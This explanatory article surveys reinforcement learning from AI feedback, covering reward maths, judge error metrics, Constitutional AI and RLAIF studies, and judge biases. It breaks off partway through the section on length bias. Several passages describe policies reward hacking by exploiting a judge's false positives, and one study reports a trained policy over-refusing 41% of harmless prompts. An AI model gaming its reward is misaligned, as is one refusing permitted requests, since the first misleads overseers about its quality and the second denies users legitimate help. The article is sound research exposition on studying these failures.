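# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback: reward labels from a single AI judge compared with labels from debate

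## What a reward label is and how its accuracy is measured

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one language model, the judge, grades the outputs of another, and the grades become the reward that training maximises. The judge usually works alone, reading a task and an answer, or a pair of answers, and returning a verdict. In debate, two models first argue about the answer in front of the judge. The comparison between the two methods depends on how often the judge's verdicts are right and which mistakes it makes.

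### How a reward changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and draws one, so the same prompt can produce a correct solution on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from older work on agents that act in an environment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. The *reward* is a number that scores the action, and a *reward label* is the score or verdict given to one output or a pair of outputs.

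Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of a common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, into four steps. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt $x$. A person, a program or a judge gives each answer $y_i$ a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \varepsilon}$$

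Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation, and $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, $A_i$, is the answer's *advantage*. In the last step the algorithm changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to the average over the group of

$$A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The second factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make answer $y_i$ more likely. The advantage determines how far to move them, and whether in that direction or the opposite one. Answers that scored above the group's average become more likely, and those that scored below it become less likely.

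This loop trains the policy using only the reward, without giving it a correct solution, so a mistaken reward changes the parameters just as a correct one does. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that round.

### Where the number comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used for ChatGPT, the numbers go back to people. Annotators typically see two answers to one prompt and pick the better, which, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. Developers then train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score $r$, and the standard model of preference takes the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ to be

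$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

so that only the difference between the scores matters. The policy trains against the reward model. Human labels are expensive, though, and developers usually collect them ahead of training. As the policy changes, they describe its current answers less and less well, a problem that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, list among the reasons for seeking another source.

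In RLAIF, a language model judge replaces the human annotator. Its preferences can be used to train a reward model, or its judgment of each new answer can be used directly as the reward. According to Liu and colleagues, AI labels have matched human labels on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. Any bias or overconfidence in the judge directly affects what the policy learns.

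The third source of reward labels is a program that checks the answer, which requires no one's judgment. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In one of Lambert's examples, the problem is to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The checker extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77, and gives a reward of 1 if they match. For code, the program runs the solution on inputs with known outputs. Such checkers make mistakes too (a crude one will reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2"), but they are inexpensive to run and don't reward a response for sounding confident.

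Many of the things people want from a language model, such as good writing and open-ended research, have no answer key to check against. Even programming can only be partly checked. Brown-Cohen and Kenton observe that a coding agent should write maintainable code, which passing the tests does not guarantee (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that accompanies a Google DeepMind paper of the same title). People can't practically judge the work themselves when a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. For such tasks, an AI judge may be the only practical source of reward.

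### Judges weaker than the models they label

Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current AI systems to supply the reward for training the next generation. The judge in this setup is normally a *weak judge*, meaning that it is less capable at the task than the policy whose outputs it labels, or will become so during training. It can fall behind because the policy keeps improving while the judge usually stays frozen.

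A weak judge can still be useful, since checking an answer often takes less skill than finding one. But it will miss some errors, and the policy gets full reward for answers that contain them. Training then favours such answers, which can lead to judge hacking, where the policy wins verdicts through the judge's errors instead of by being right. Debate adds an opposing model, as capable as the policy, in the hope that it will point out errors the judge would miss on its own.

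Measuring a judge's accuracy requires knowing which answers are right, so much of the research uses mathematics, code and logic puzzles. These tasks come with ground truth, such as a reference answer, a set of tests or a hidden solution. The judge labels the answers without seeing the ground truth, and researchers then check its labels against it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reference answers out of the reward because, it argues, if real tasks had such answers, developers would train on them directly and not need a judge. One comparison run does train on the reference answers, to give a rough ceiling for what a judge's labels could achieve.

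Measuring accuracy against known answers has three weaknesses. First, a method that helps a judge check arithmetic may not help a judge of essays, and Elasky and colleagues call the transfer from checkable tasks to fuzzier ones a hypothesis that their experiments do not test. Second, the known answer in mathematics generally covers only the final result, so a correct number at the end of a flawed argument counts as right. Third, answer keys contain errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, are wrong.

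### Two kinds of mistake

The judge can accept or reject an answer, and the answer can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. A confusion matrix is a table showing how often each one occurs.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Judge rejects** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, $FP/(FP+TN)$. The false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, $FN/(FN+TP)$.

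Within a single round of training, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one appear to have symmetric effects. In a group of four answers, two right and two wrong, correct labels give the right answers an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the judge accepts one wrong answer, the three accepted answers get about +0.58 and the remaining wrong one about −1.73, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat the wrong answer that was accepted. If the judge instead rejects one right answer, the other right answer gets about +1.73 and the rejected one about −0.58, the same as the two wrong ones.

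Rad and colleagues find the same symmetry over a whole training run when errors fall at random. In their mathematical model the direction of learning depends only on the sign of

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

The policy improves when $J$ is above zero, at a speed that depends on $J$, drifts when $J$ is zero, and gets worse when $J$ is below zero. A one-point increase in either error rate lowers $J$ by the same amount.

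False positives and false negatives affect training differently when the errors follow a pattern, as a judge's errors usually do. Suppose a judge accepts any answer that opens with a certain phrase. The policy will occasionally produce the phrase by chance, earn a reward, and use it more often, until nearly every answer opens with it and earns full marks. The rewards within a group then no longer differ, so training stops pushing the policy towards correct answers. A judge that wrongly rejects answers in a certain format doesn't have this effect, because the policy moves towards other correct answers, which still earn their reward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested patterned errors of both kinds in an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker, and the results fit this account. Patterned false negatives mostly delayed learning, while patterned false positives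 could halt it early or ruin the policy's accuracy.

Elasky and colleagues say that false positives teach the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false negatives only withhold reward. False negatives do mostly withhold reward, but the comparison within the group also makes the policy less likely to repeat a right answer that was rejected, as the example of four shows. Gupta and Joshi cite studies in which false rejections slowed early learning and lowered final accuracy. They add that false positives do the most damage when the policy can learn to trigger them.

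The kind of error a judge makes therefore matters as much as the number of errors, and AI judges tend to make the more dangerous kind, accepting wrong answers. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, this is the main error of language-model judges, whereas programs that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting right answers, with exceptions on both sides.

### Scoring the judge

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. It counts the two kinds of mistake together, so it doesn't show how often a judge makes each one. A judge can also have high accuracy when its labels carry no information. For example, if the policy answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that accepts every answer is 90% accurate. The studies of debate and single judges therefore rely on two other scores.

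The first builds on F1, which combines precision and recall. For right answers, precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, $TP/(TP+FP)$, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, $TP/(TP+FN)$. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. The same calculation works for wrong answers, with rejection as the verdict to get right:

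$$F1_{\text{right}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN} \qquad F1_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{2TN}{2TN + FP + FN}$$

*Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. A judge that accepts everything scores zero on the wrong answers, so its macro-F1 cannot exceed 0.5, however good the policy is. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because the share of right answers varied between their settings and because some ways of presenting an answer make a judge more likely to agree with it.

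The second score is the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), the ordinary correlation between verdict and truth when both are yes-or-no:

$$MCC = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{N_{\text{accepted}} \; N_{\text{rejected}} \; N_{\text{right}} \; N_{\text{wrong}}}}$$

The terms under the root are the numbers of answers that the judge accepted and rejected, and the numbers that are actually right and wrong. The coefficient ranges from −1 (every verdict is wrong) to 1 (every verdict is right), and 0 means the judge performs at chance. Kenton and colleagues prefer it to accuracy because it uses all four counts, reflects both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, and is less distorted when right answers far outnumber wrong ones.

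Suppose a policy produces 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and two judges label them. Judge 1 accepts 57 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, while Judge 2, which is stricter, accepts 36 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| TP / FN | 57 / 3 | 36 / 24 |
| FP / TN | 24 / 16 | 3 / 37 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 73% |
| False positive rate | 60% | 7.5% |
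| False negative rate | 5% | 40% |
| F1, right answers | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| F1, wrong answers | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| MCC | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Both judges make 27 mistakes, so their accuracy is the same, but Judge 1 rewards wrong answers far more often. It rewards 81 answers, of which 24 (about 30%) are wrong, while Judge 2 rewards only 39, of which 3 are wrong. A policy trained with Judge 2 would learn more slowly on some questions, because Judge 2 rejects 24 correct answers, but it would have much less chance to learn which wrong answers earn a reward. Macro-F1 and MCC both rank Judge 2 higher. However, neither was designed to penalise false positives more heavily than false negatives, and the judges differ much less in macro-F1 than in false positive rate.

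Accuracy and MCC also depend on the mix of right and wrong answers, which changes during training. Suppose the policy improves until 90% of its answers are right, while Judge 1 still accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Out of 200 answers, it accepts 171 of the 180 right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Its accuracy rises from 73% to 89.5% and its MCC falls from 0.44 to 0.38, even though its acceptance rates have not changed. A modest fall in MCC during training can therefore come from the policy's improvement alone. The false positive rate shows whether the judge has started accepting a larger share of wrong answers.

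## How a single AI judge labels outputs for training

Anthropic published the first version of RLAIF in December 2022, in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The aim was to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without paying people to label them. A language model supplied the labels instead, following a short list of written principles called the "constitution". Developers have since changed almost every part of the procedure, but they still turn the judge's verdicts into gradient updates in a recognisably similar way.

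### A written principle and two answers

Bai and colleagues had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then fine-tuned a model on the rewrites to get the starting policy. This policy wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour, and a separate language model acted as the judge. The judge's prompt contained the conversation, one principle, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". Under one principle, the judge had to choose the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

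Bai and colleagues took the probabilities the judge gave to (A) and (B) as the next token and rescaled them to sum to one. If (A) gets 0.7 and (B) gets 0.3, those two numbers are the label. This is a *soft label*, whereas a *hard label* records only the winner, as 1 and 0. Soft labels worked much better, which the researchers attributed to calibration, meaning that when the judge gave an answer a 70% chance of being the better one, it was right about 70% of the time. The researchers also wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each pair, which made the reward model more robust than using a single principle did.

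In a variant, the judge reasoned in writing before it chose. This improved larger models' accuracy on a test set of 438 comparisons. But the reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0% or 100% and no longer calibrated. Bai and colleagues therefore limited every label to between 40% and 60%. Without that limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

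They then trained a reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and trained the policy against it. Crowdworkers found the result less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels alone, although policies trained for too long began to put stock phrases of reassurance into most answers. The comparison does not isolate the effect of using AI labels, because the instructions given to people also differed. Crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones. The people who labelled the training data for the model trained on human labels alone were not told this, and their labels probably rewarded evasion.

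### The same pairs with human and AI labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google later ran a more controlled comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). They had a language model relabel answer pairs that people had already labelled, then trained one policy on each set of labels. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The judge was the large version of PaLM 2, Google's main language model in 2023, and the policy was a much smaller version.

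The judge's prompt had up to four parts. A preamble described the task, either in a sentence or in the kind of detail that human annotators get. Some prompts then gave a few worked examples. Next came the post and the two candidate summaries, and the prompt closed with "Preferred Summary=". The researchers took the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ of the tokens "1" and "2" and turned them into a preference for the candidate in first place:

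$$p_1 = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}$$

The order of the summaries affects the judge's choice, so they ran every prompt twice, swapping the summaries the second time, and averaged the results. To get written reasoning, they replaced the prompt's closing words with a request to explain which summary was better. They then added the judge's explanation to the prompt, restored the closing words, and read the probabilities as before.

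### From the label to the gradient

The preference formula given earlier is known as the Bradley-Terry model. For a reward model $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$, it makes the probability that answer $y_A$ to prompt $x$ beats answer $y_B$ equal to $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta = r_\phi(x, y_A) - r_\phi(x, y_B)$ and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With hard labels, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

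where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. With a soft label $p$ for answer A, the loss on one pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$. For a single pair, training stops moving the scores when the reward model's preference, $\sigma(\Delta)$, equals the judge's, $p$. This happens at $\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a label of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.6 between the two scores, and a label of 0.60 to a gap of 0.41. Limiting overconfident labels stopped the reward model from spreading its scores so far apart, which helps explain why doing so improved behaviour in Bai and colleagues' work.

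The policy $\pi_\theta$ then trains to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[(1-\beta)\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x) \,\|\, \pi_{SFT}(y|x)\big)\right]$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{SFT}$. It discourages the policy from drifting towards odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. The constant $\beta$, which Lee and colleagues set to 0.05, controls the strength of the penalty.

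### One label worked by hand

Suppose a Reddit post tells of someone who bought a used computer without asking their mother, who now wants it returned. Summary A gives the price and mentions that some of the money came from a family card. Summary B says only that the mother is angry. The judge returns these (invented) log-probabilities:

| Order | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | Preference for first place | Preference for A |
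|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | −0.25 | −1.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B first | −0.55 | −0.96 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The judge preferred whichever summary came first, but more strongly when A came first. The averaged label is $(0.80 + 0.40)/2 = 0.60$ for A and 0.40 for B. A hard label from a single order would have given an outright win to whichever summary came first.

Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5. Then $\Delta = -0.3$, and the reward model gives A a 43% chance of being preferred. The derivative is $0.43 - 0.60 = -0.17$, so the next training step raises A's score and lowers B's. A hard label for A would have made the derivative $-0.57$, which is more than three times as large in magnitude.

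Later, the policy writes a new summary, and the trained reward model scores it at 0.9. The policy is 3.3 times as likely to write this summary as the starting model was, and the logarithm of 3.3 is about 1.2, which is a one-sample estimate of the divergence. The penalised reward is $0.95 \times 0.9 - 0.05 \times 1.2 \approx 0.80$. Lee and colleagues compare each reward with a learned estimate of the policy's usual reward, instead of a group average. If that estimate is 0.60, the advantage is +0.20, and the policy becomes more likely to write this summary again. The judge never read this summary and affected its score only through the reward model, which was trained on the judge's verdicts on thousands of other pairs.

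### How the AI labels compared with human ones

With the shortest prompt, PaLM 2's labels for the summaries matched the human choice 76.1% of the time. A detailed preamble and written reasoning raised this to 78.0%. Human annotators agree with one another on 73% to 77% of such pairs, so the judge appears to do as well as a person. The comparison probably favors the judge, though, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the annotator had been confident. With the best prompts, agreement with the human choice was 69.1% for helpful dialogue and 72.1% for harmless dialogue. The judge's size mattered more than the prompt's wording. On summaries, the middle-sized PaLM 2 reached 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%.

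People preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model's 71% of the time, and those from the policy trained on human labels 73% of the time. When people compared the two trained policies directly, each won 50% of the time. Both wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and correcting for length lowers their win rates against it to 59% and 61%. AI and human labels also gave similar results in helpful dialogue. In harmless dialogue, human raters found 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels, and 64% for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67.

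None of these tasks has an answer key. The 78% measures how often the judge makes the same choice as a person, so it is weak evidence of whether the judge would notice an error that a person would miss.

Lee and colleagues also trained two summarising policies that differed only in the judge's prompt. The judge's labels agreed with people 78.0% of the time under one prompt and 76.1% under the other. Human raters preferred the policy trained on the more accurate labels in 59% of comparisons, yet the reward model used to train it predicted human choices less accurately (74.2% against 77.9%). The researchers concluded that the only sure way to assess a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people judge the result. Likewise, evidence that debate gives more accurate labels does not by itself show that it trains better models.

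### Skipping the reward model

A reward model goes out of date as the policy changes, just as human labels do, a problem that Lee and colleagues call staleness. Their remedy, *direct RLAIF*, has the judge score each new answer during training. The prompt asks for a mark from 1 to 10, and the score is the average mark weighted by the judge's probabilities:

$$s(y|x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

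If a judge puts probability 0.5 on a score of 7, 0.3 on 8 and 0.2 on 6, the answer's score is the weighted average, 7.1. The researchers then rescale the score to between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward.

When the smallest PaLM 2 was the judge, people preferred summaries from direct RLAIF to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same judge's labels were used to train a reward model. In helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and people preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. A judge can therefore help improve a policy as capable as itself, at least on the qualities people notice in a short conversation.

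Direct scoring takes more computation during training because the judge must score every answer the policy generates. It also trains the policy on the judge's errors, with no reward model in between.

### Scoring one answer or comparing several

Direct RLAIF uses *pointwise* judging, in which the judge scores one answer at a time. In *pairwise* judging it picks the better of two, and in *listwise* judging the best of several. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the same models as both pointwise and pairwise judges in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. Their main benchmark consists of pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to questions in mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each judge ranked correctly, with and without the ability to run code. Xu and colleagues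 trained the two TIR-Judge models themselves.

| Judge | Pointwise | Pairwise | Pointwise, with code | Pairwise, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 60.6 | 60.4 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1 | 65.5 | 56.7 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9 | 74.8 | 67.1 | 78.0 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 4B | – | – | 69.8 | 76.3 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | – | – | 70.3 | 75.7 |

Seeing both answers together improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's judging by 13 points but did not help the smallest model. Ties may account for some of the improvement, since a pointwise judge, which scores each answer separately, can give both the same score. A second answer also helps the judge find errors, because where two solutions differ, at least one is wrong, and the difference shows which step to check.

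Comparison has two drawbacks as a source of reward. First, it takes more calls to the judge. Scoring eight answers takes eight calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. Second, a comparison always produces a winner, so when both answers are wrong, one still earns a reward that a pointwise judge could have withheld. Kenton and colleagues also found that hacking developed faster in a pairwise variant of their set-up.

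For tasks with right and wrong answers, a pointwise judge can answer yes or no, but the policy learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same verdict. Using the probability of "yes" as the reward keeps the differences between answers. This probability is computed from the two tokens' raw scores (their *logits*), in the same way as Lee and colleagues' preference for "1". The differences need to be meaningful because group relative policy optimisation divides by the group's standard deviation. Two answers scored 0.93 and two scored 0.92 therefore get advantages of about +1 and −1, as if the judge had accepted two and rejected two. If the probability is uncalibrated, small fluctuations in the judge's confidence can produce full-sized updates.

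### Reference answers

For some tasks, the correct answer is known, but a program cannot reliably tell whether the policy's answer matches it. A judge that sees both answers has an easier job than one that must work out the truth alone. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, trained a model to answer questions by searching the web. Such agents are usually rewarded for the number of words their answer shares with the reference. This gives a high score to "the treaty of 1847" when the reference is "the treaty of 1848", because three of the four words match. Replacing the word count with a cheap AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, produced a much better agent. The judge agreed with the stronger model that graded the final tests in 97.62% of cases. The two models come from the same family and could make the same mistakes,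 but using a small OpenAI model as the training judge made no clear difference, and the researchers' own checks of 100 of the stronger model's verdicts agreed strongly with them.

AI judges can also correct programs that check mathematics. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues at Meta (2026) collected 168 answers on which a standard rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether the answer was equivalent to the reference. Human labelers agreed with o3 on 94% of them. Because the sample contains only disagreements, this figure is not either checker's overall error rate, but it suggests that rule-based checkers are unreliable when the answer is a matrix or a piecewise function instead of a number.

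These results do not extend to judging without a reference answer, because recognising that two expressions are equal takes much less skill than deciding whether an unfamiliar solution is correct.

### Rubrics

Where no reference exists, developers can give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria that is either general or written for a single prompt. Lee and colleagues used an early example, a detailed preamble that defined coherence, accuracy and coverage and asked the judge to weigh them. The preamble raised the judge's agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries but barely changed it on helpful dialogue (67.8% to 67.6%). Lee and colleagues suggest that helpfulness is simple enough for the judge to assess without instructions.

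A judge with a rubric still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion and how to combine the results. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) use fixed rules for the second decision. Their language model fills in a form of ten attributes, such as the topic of the request, whether it asks for step-by-step instructions, and whether the response is a refusal. Eight rules turn the form into a verdict. For example, refusing a request for instructions on a sensitive topic counts as a justified refusal. A fixed ranking of the verdicts then determines which of two answers is preferred, so anyone can recompute the label from the stored form without calling the model again.

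This makes a wrong label traceable but no less likely. The model failed to produce a valid form for 8 of 200 test prompts, all of them harmful requests about self-harm. A policy trained on 465 of the resulting pairs refused 85% of toxic prompts, but also 41% of harmless prompts that resembled them. Lyu and Rahmani did not check whether the model filled in the responses' attributes correctly.

### Reasoning, repeated votes and tools

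Written reasoning lets the judge work through an answer before giving a verdict. With Lee and colleagues' short preamble, it raised the judge's agreement with people by about one point on each of the three tasks, but with their detailed preamble it helped only on summaries. The gains should be larger where a verdict depends on following a calculation. Most recent judges reason at length before they answer.

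Reasoning also adds randomness, since the judge may reason differently each time and reach a different verdict. Averaging several sampled verdicts is meant to reduce this randomness. Bai and colleagues got a small improvement from averaging five samples, but Lee and colleagues found that agreement fell from 78.0% with one explanation to 72.8% when they averaged sixteen. However, they generated the single explanation by choosing the most probable token at every step, and the sixteen by random sampling. Agreement fell steadily as they made the sampling more random, and sixteen samples did no worse than four, so the drop probably came from poorer explanations rather than from averaging.

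Averaging a judge's repeated votes cannot remove an error that the judge makes consistently. If the judge accepts a particular wrong answer 80% of the time, averaging a hundred votes gives that answer a reward of about 0.8. Votes from several models can help when the models make different mistakes.

Running code can fix errors, such as miscounting, that neither reasoning nor voting can. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the task was to write a letter entirely in capitals that used the letter O at least 40 times. Without tools, Qwen3-8B counted 23 Os in one response and 20 in the other, then chose the second because it supposedly had more. The trained judge wrote a short program that counted 58 and 60 and showed that only the first response was all in capitals. As the table shows, Qwen3-8B got worse at pointwise judging when it could run code, and improved only after training.

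### Training the judge itself

Reinforcement learning can train a judge much as it trains a policy. The judge reads two answers whose correct ranking is known, reasons, and gives a verdict. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the known ranking and 0 otherwise. J1, which Meta published in 2025, is an early judge of this kind. Xu and colleagues cite scores of 59.2% for its 8-billion-parameter version and 72.8% for its 70-billion-parameter version on the benchmark in the table above. Qwen3-8B scores 65.5% without this training, which is higher than the J1 model of the same size, so the choice of starting model can matter more than the training.

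Xu and colleagues trained judges on about 26,000 pairs. To earn full reward, a judge had to reach the right verdict, keep to the required format and run no more than three pieces of code, all without errors. A correct verdict that broke one of the other conditions earned a tenth as much. They also trained a text-only judge on the same data. The judge with tools did better on reasoning and instruction-following, while the text-only judge was slightly ahead on chat and safety. They used the judges to pick the best of several finished answers but not to train a policy, so their results do not show how reliable the judges remain when a policy optimises against them.

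Rewarding a judge only for the right verdict gives it no information about why that verdict was right. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that this matters most for subjective tasks, where the verdict depends on which criteria the judge applies. Their method uses the short explanations that human annotators often write alongside their choices. One copy of the judge sees the explanation, and a second copy is trained without it to bring its word-by-word predictions closer to the first's. Judges trained this way scored 2 to 9 percentage points higher on subjective categories than judges trained only on the verdict, and about the same on objective ones.

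Another flaw of the all-or-nothing reward is that it doesn't reflect how far a numerical mark is from the correct one. If the correct mark is 5, a judge that gives 4 gets no more reward than one that gives 1. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises the squared distance between the correct mark and the judge's probability-weighted average mark, the same kind of average that direct RLAIF uses. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this raised the correlation with the correct marks by 0.18 over the untrained model and by 0.08 over supervised training. Training with the all-or-nothing reward lowered the correlation.

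Aggarwal and colleagues go further and use a trained judge to train a policy, in a method they call RLLM. They first train the judge on the policy's own answers to problems with known solutions. The judge then compares several of the policy's answers at once, and its verdicts become the reward. They report that this produced better policies than a conventional reward model or a rule-based checker, on mathematics and physics problems as well as on instruction-following. The trained judge also did better than larger models that were only prompted to judge, including one with about 120 billion parameters. A weak judge's disadvantage therefore depends partly on training, and studies that compare debate with an untrained single judge may overstate the benefit of debate.

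### How developers use AI judges

Developers' technical reports describe mixtures of these methods. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes three sources of reward in the final stage of training, which covers more than 20 kinds of task. Programs score the answers they can check, an earlier Qwen model compares answers with a reference where one exists, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores the rest. The team chose a language model for the comparison because strict rules reject too many correct answers.

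Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* report (2025) describes a model that judges its own answers on open-ended tasks. It compares them in pairs against general rubrics, rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that staff write for particular kinds of request. Throughout training, the developers update the judge on tasks with checkable answers so that it improves along with the policy. They acknowledge that their rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes using a language model as the judge for general tasks, with a separate rubric for each prompt.

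AI judges are also used to apply safety rules during training. Lyu and Rahmani point out that in three recent OpenAI methods, a language model still decides whether an answer satisfies a written rule.

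## Where a single judge's labels fail, before and during training

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of answers before they train a policy against it. These tests find existing errors, such as favoring whichever answer comes first or accepting wrong solutions that are well written. During training, the policy's answers change, and it can learn to exploit those errors.

### Agreement with people and accuracy

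Lee and colleagues reported that their judge of summaries agreed with people 78% of the time. Measuring a judge's accuracy instead requires pairs in which one answer is correct regardless of what anyone prefers. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes JudgeBench as a benchmark of such pairs.

A judge can predict ordinary preferences well but be poor at identifying correct answers to hard questions. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares judges on JudgeBench and on RewardBench, which it treats as a test of ordinary preference. Skywork, a reward model, picks the better answer in 94.0% of the RewardBench pairs but only 71.1% of the JudgeBench pairs. PairRM, another reward model, drops from 65.5% to 54.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge JEV scored 75.1% on JudgeBench pairs whose answers were about equally long, so a bias toward long answers cannot explain its errors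 there. The judge it was compared with scored 94.1% on the same pairs. Some judges can therefore identify correct answers to hard questions, but a preference benchmark is a poor way to find them.

### Position and length

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described three biases in language models that judged chat assistants. Judges favour an answer because of its position, because of its length, or because they wrote it themselves. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) traces the later work on each bias.

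Position bias is the easiest to test for because the test needs no answer key. If swapping the order of two answers changes which one the judge prefers, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports such a test on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs, and judges from the MiniMax series changed theirs on 11.7% to 14.7%. More accurate judges changed their verdicts less often (correlation of −0.957 across eight judges).

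These flips explain only part of a weak judge's errors. When the verdict depends on the order of the two responses, the judge is right exactly half the time, so flipping on 32% of pairs lowers its accuracy by at most 16 points. But Qwen3-1.7B was right on only about 46% of LLMBar pairs.

Running the same prompt again won't reveal a position bias, because a biased judge can repeat the same verdict. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers about 541,000 judgments by 21 judges, two judges in commercial use had repeatability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. Judges usually favour the first answer. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark covering five languages, they did so in every language and on every criterion, including truthfulness. Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, removes this preference from the label, but where position alone decided the verdict, the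 averaged label contains no information about which answer is better.

The evidence on length is less consistent, partly because researchers measure it in different ways. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a difference between two accuracies:

$$LB = \text{Acc}_{\text{better answer is longer}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{better answer is shorter}}$$

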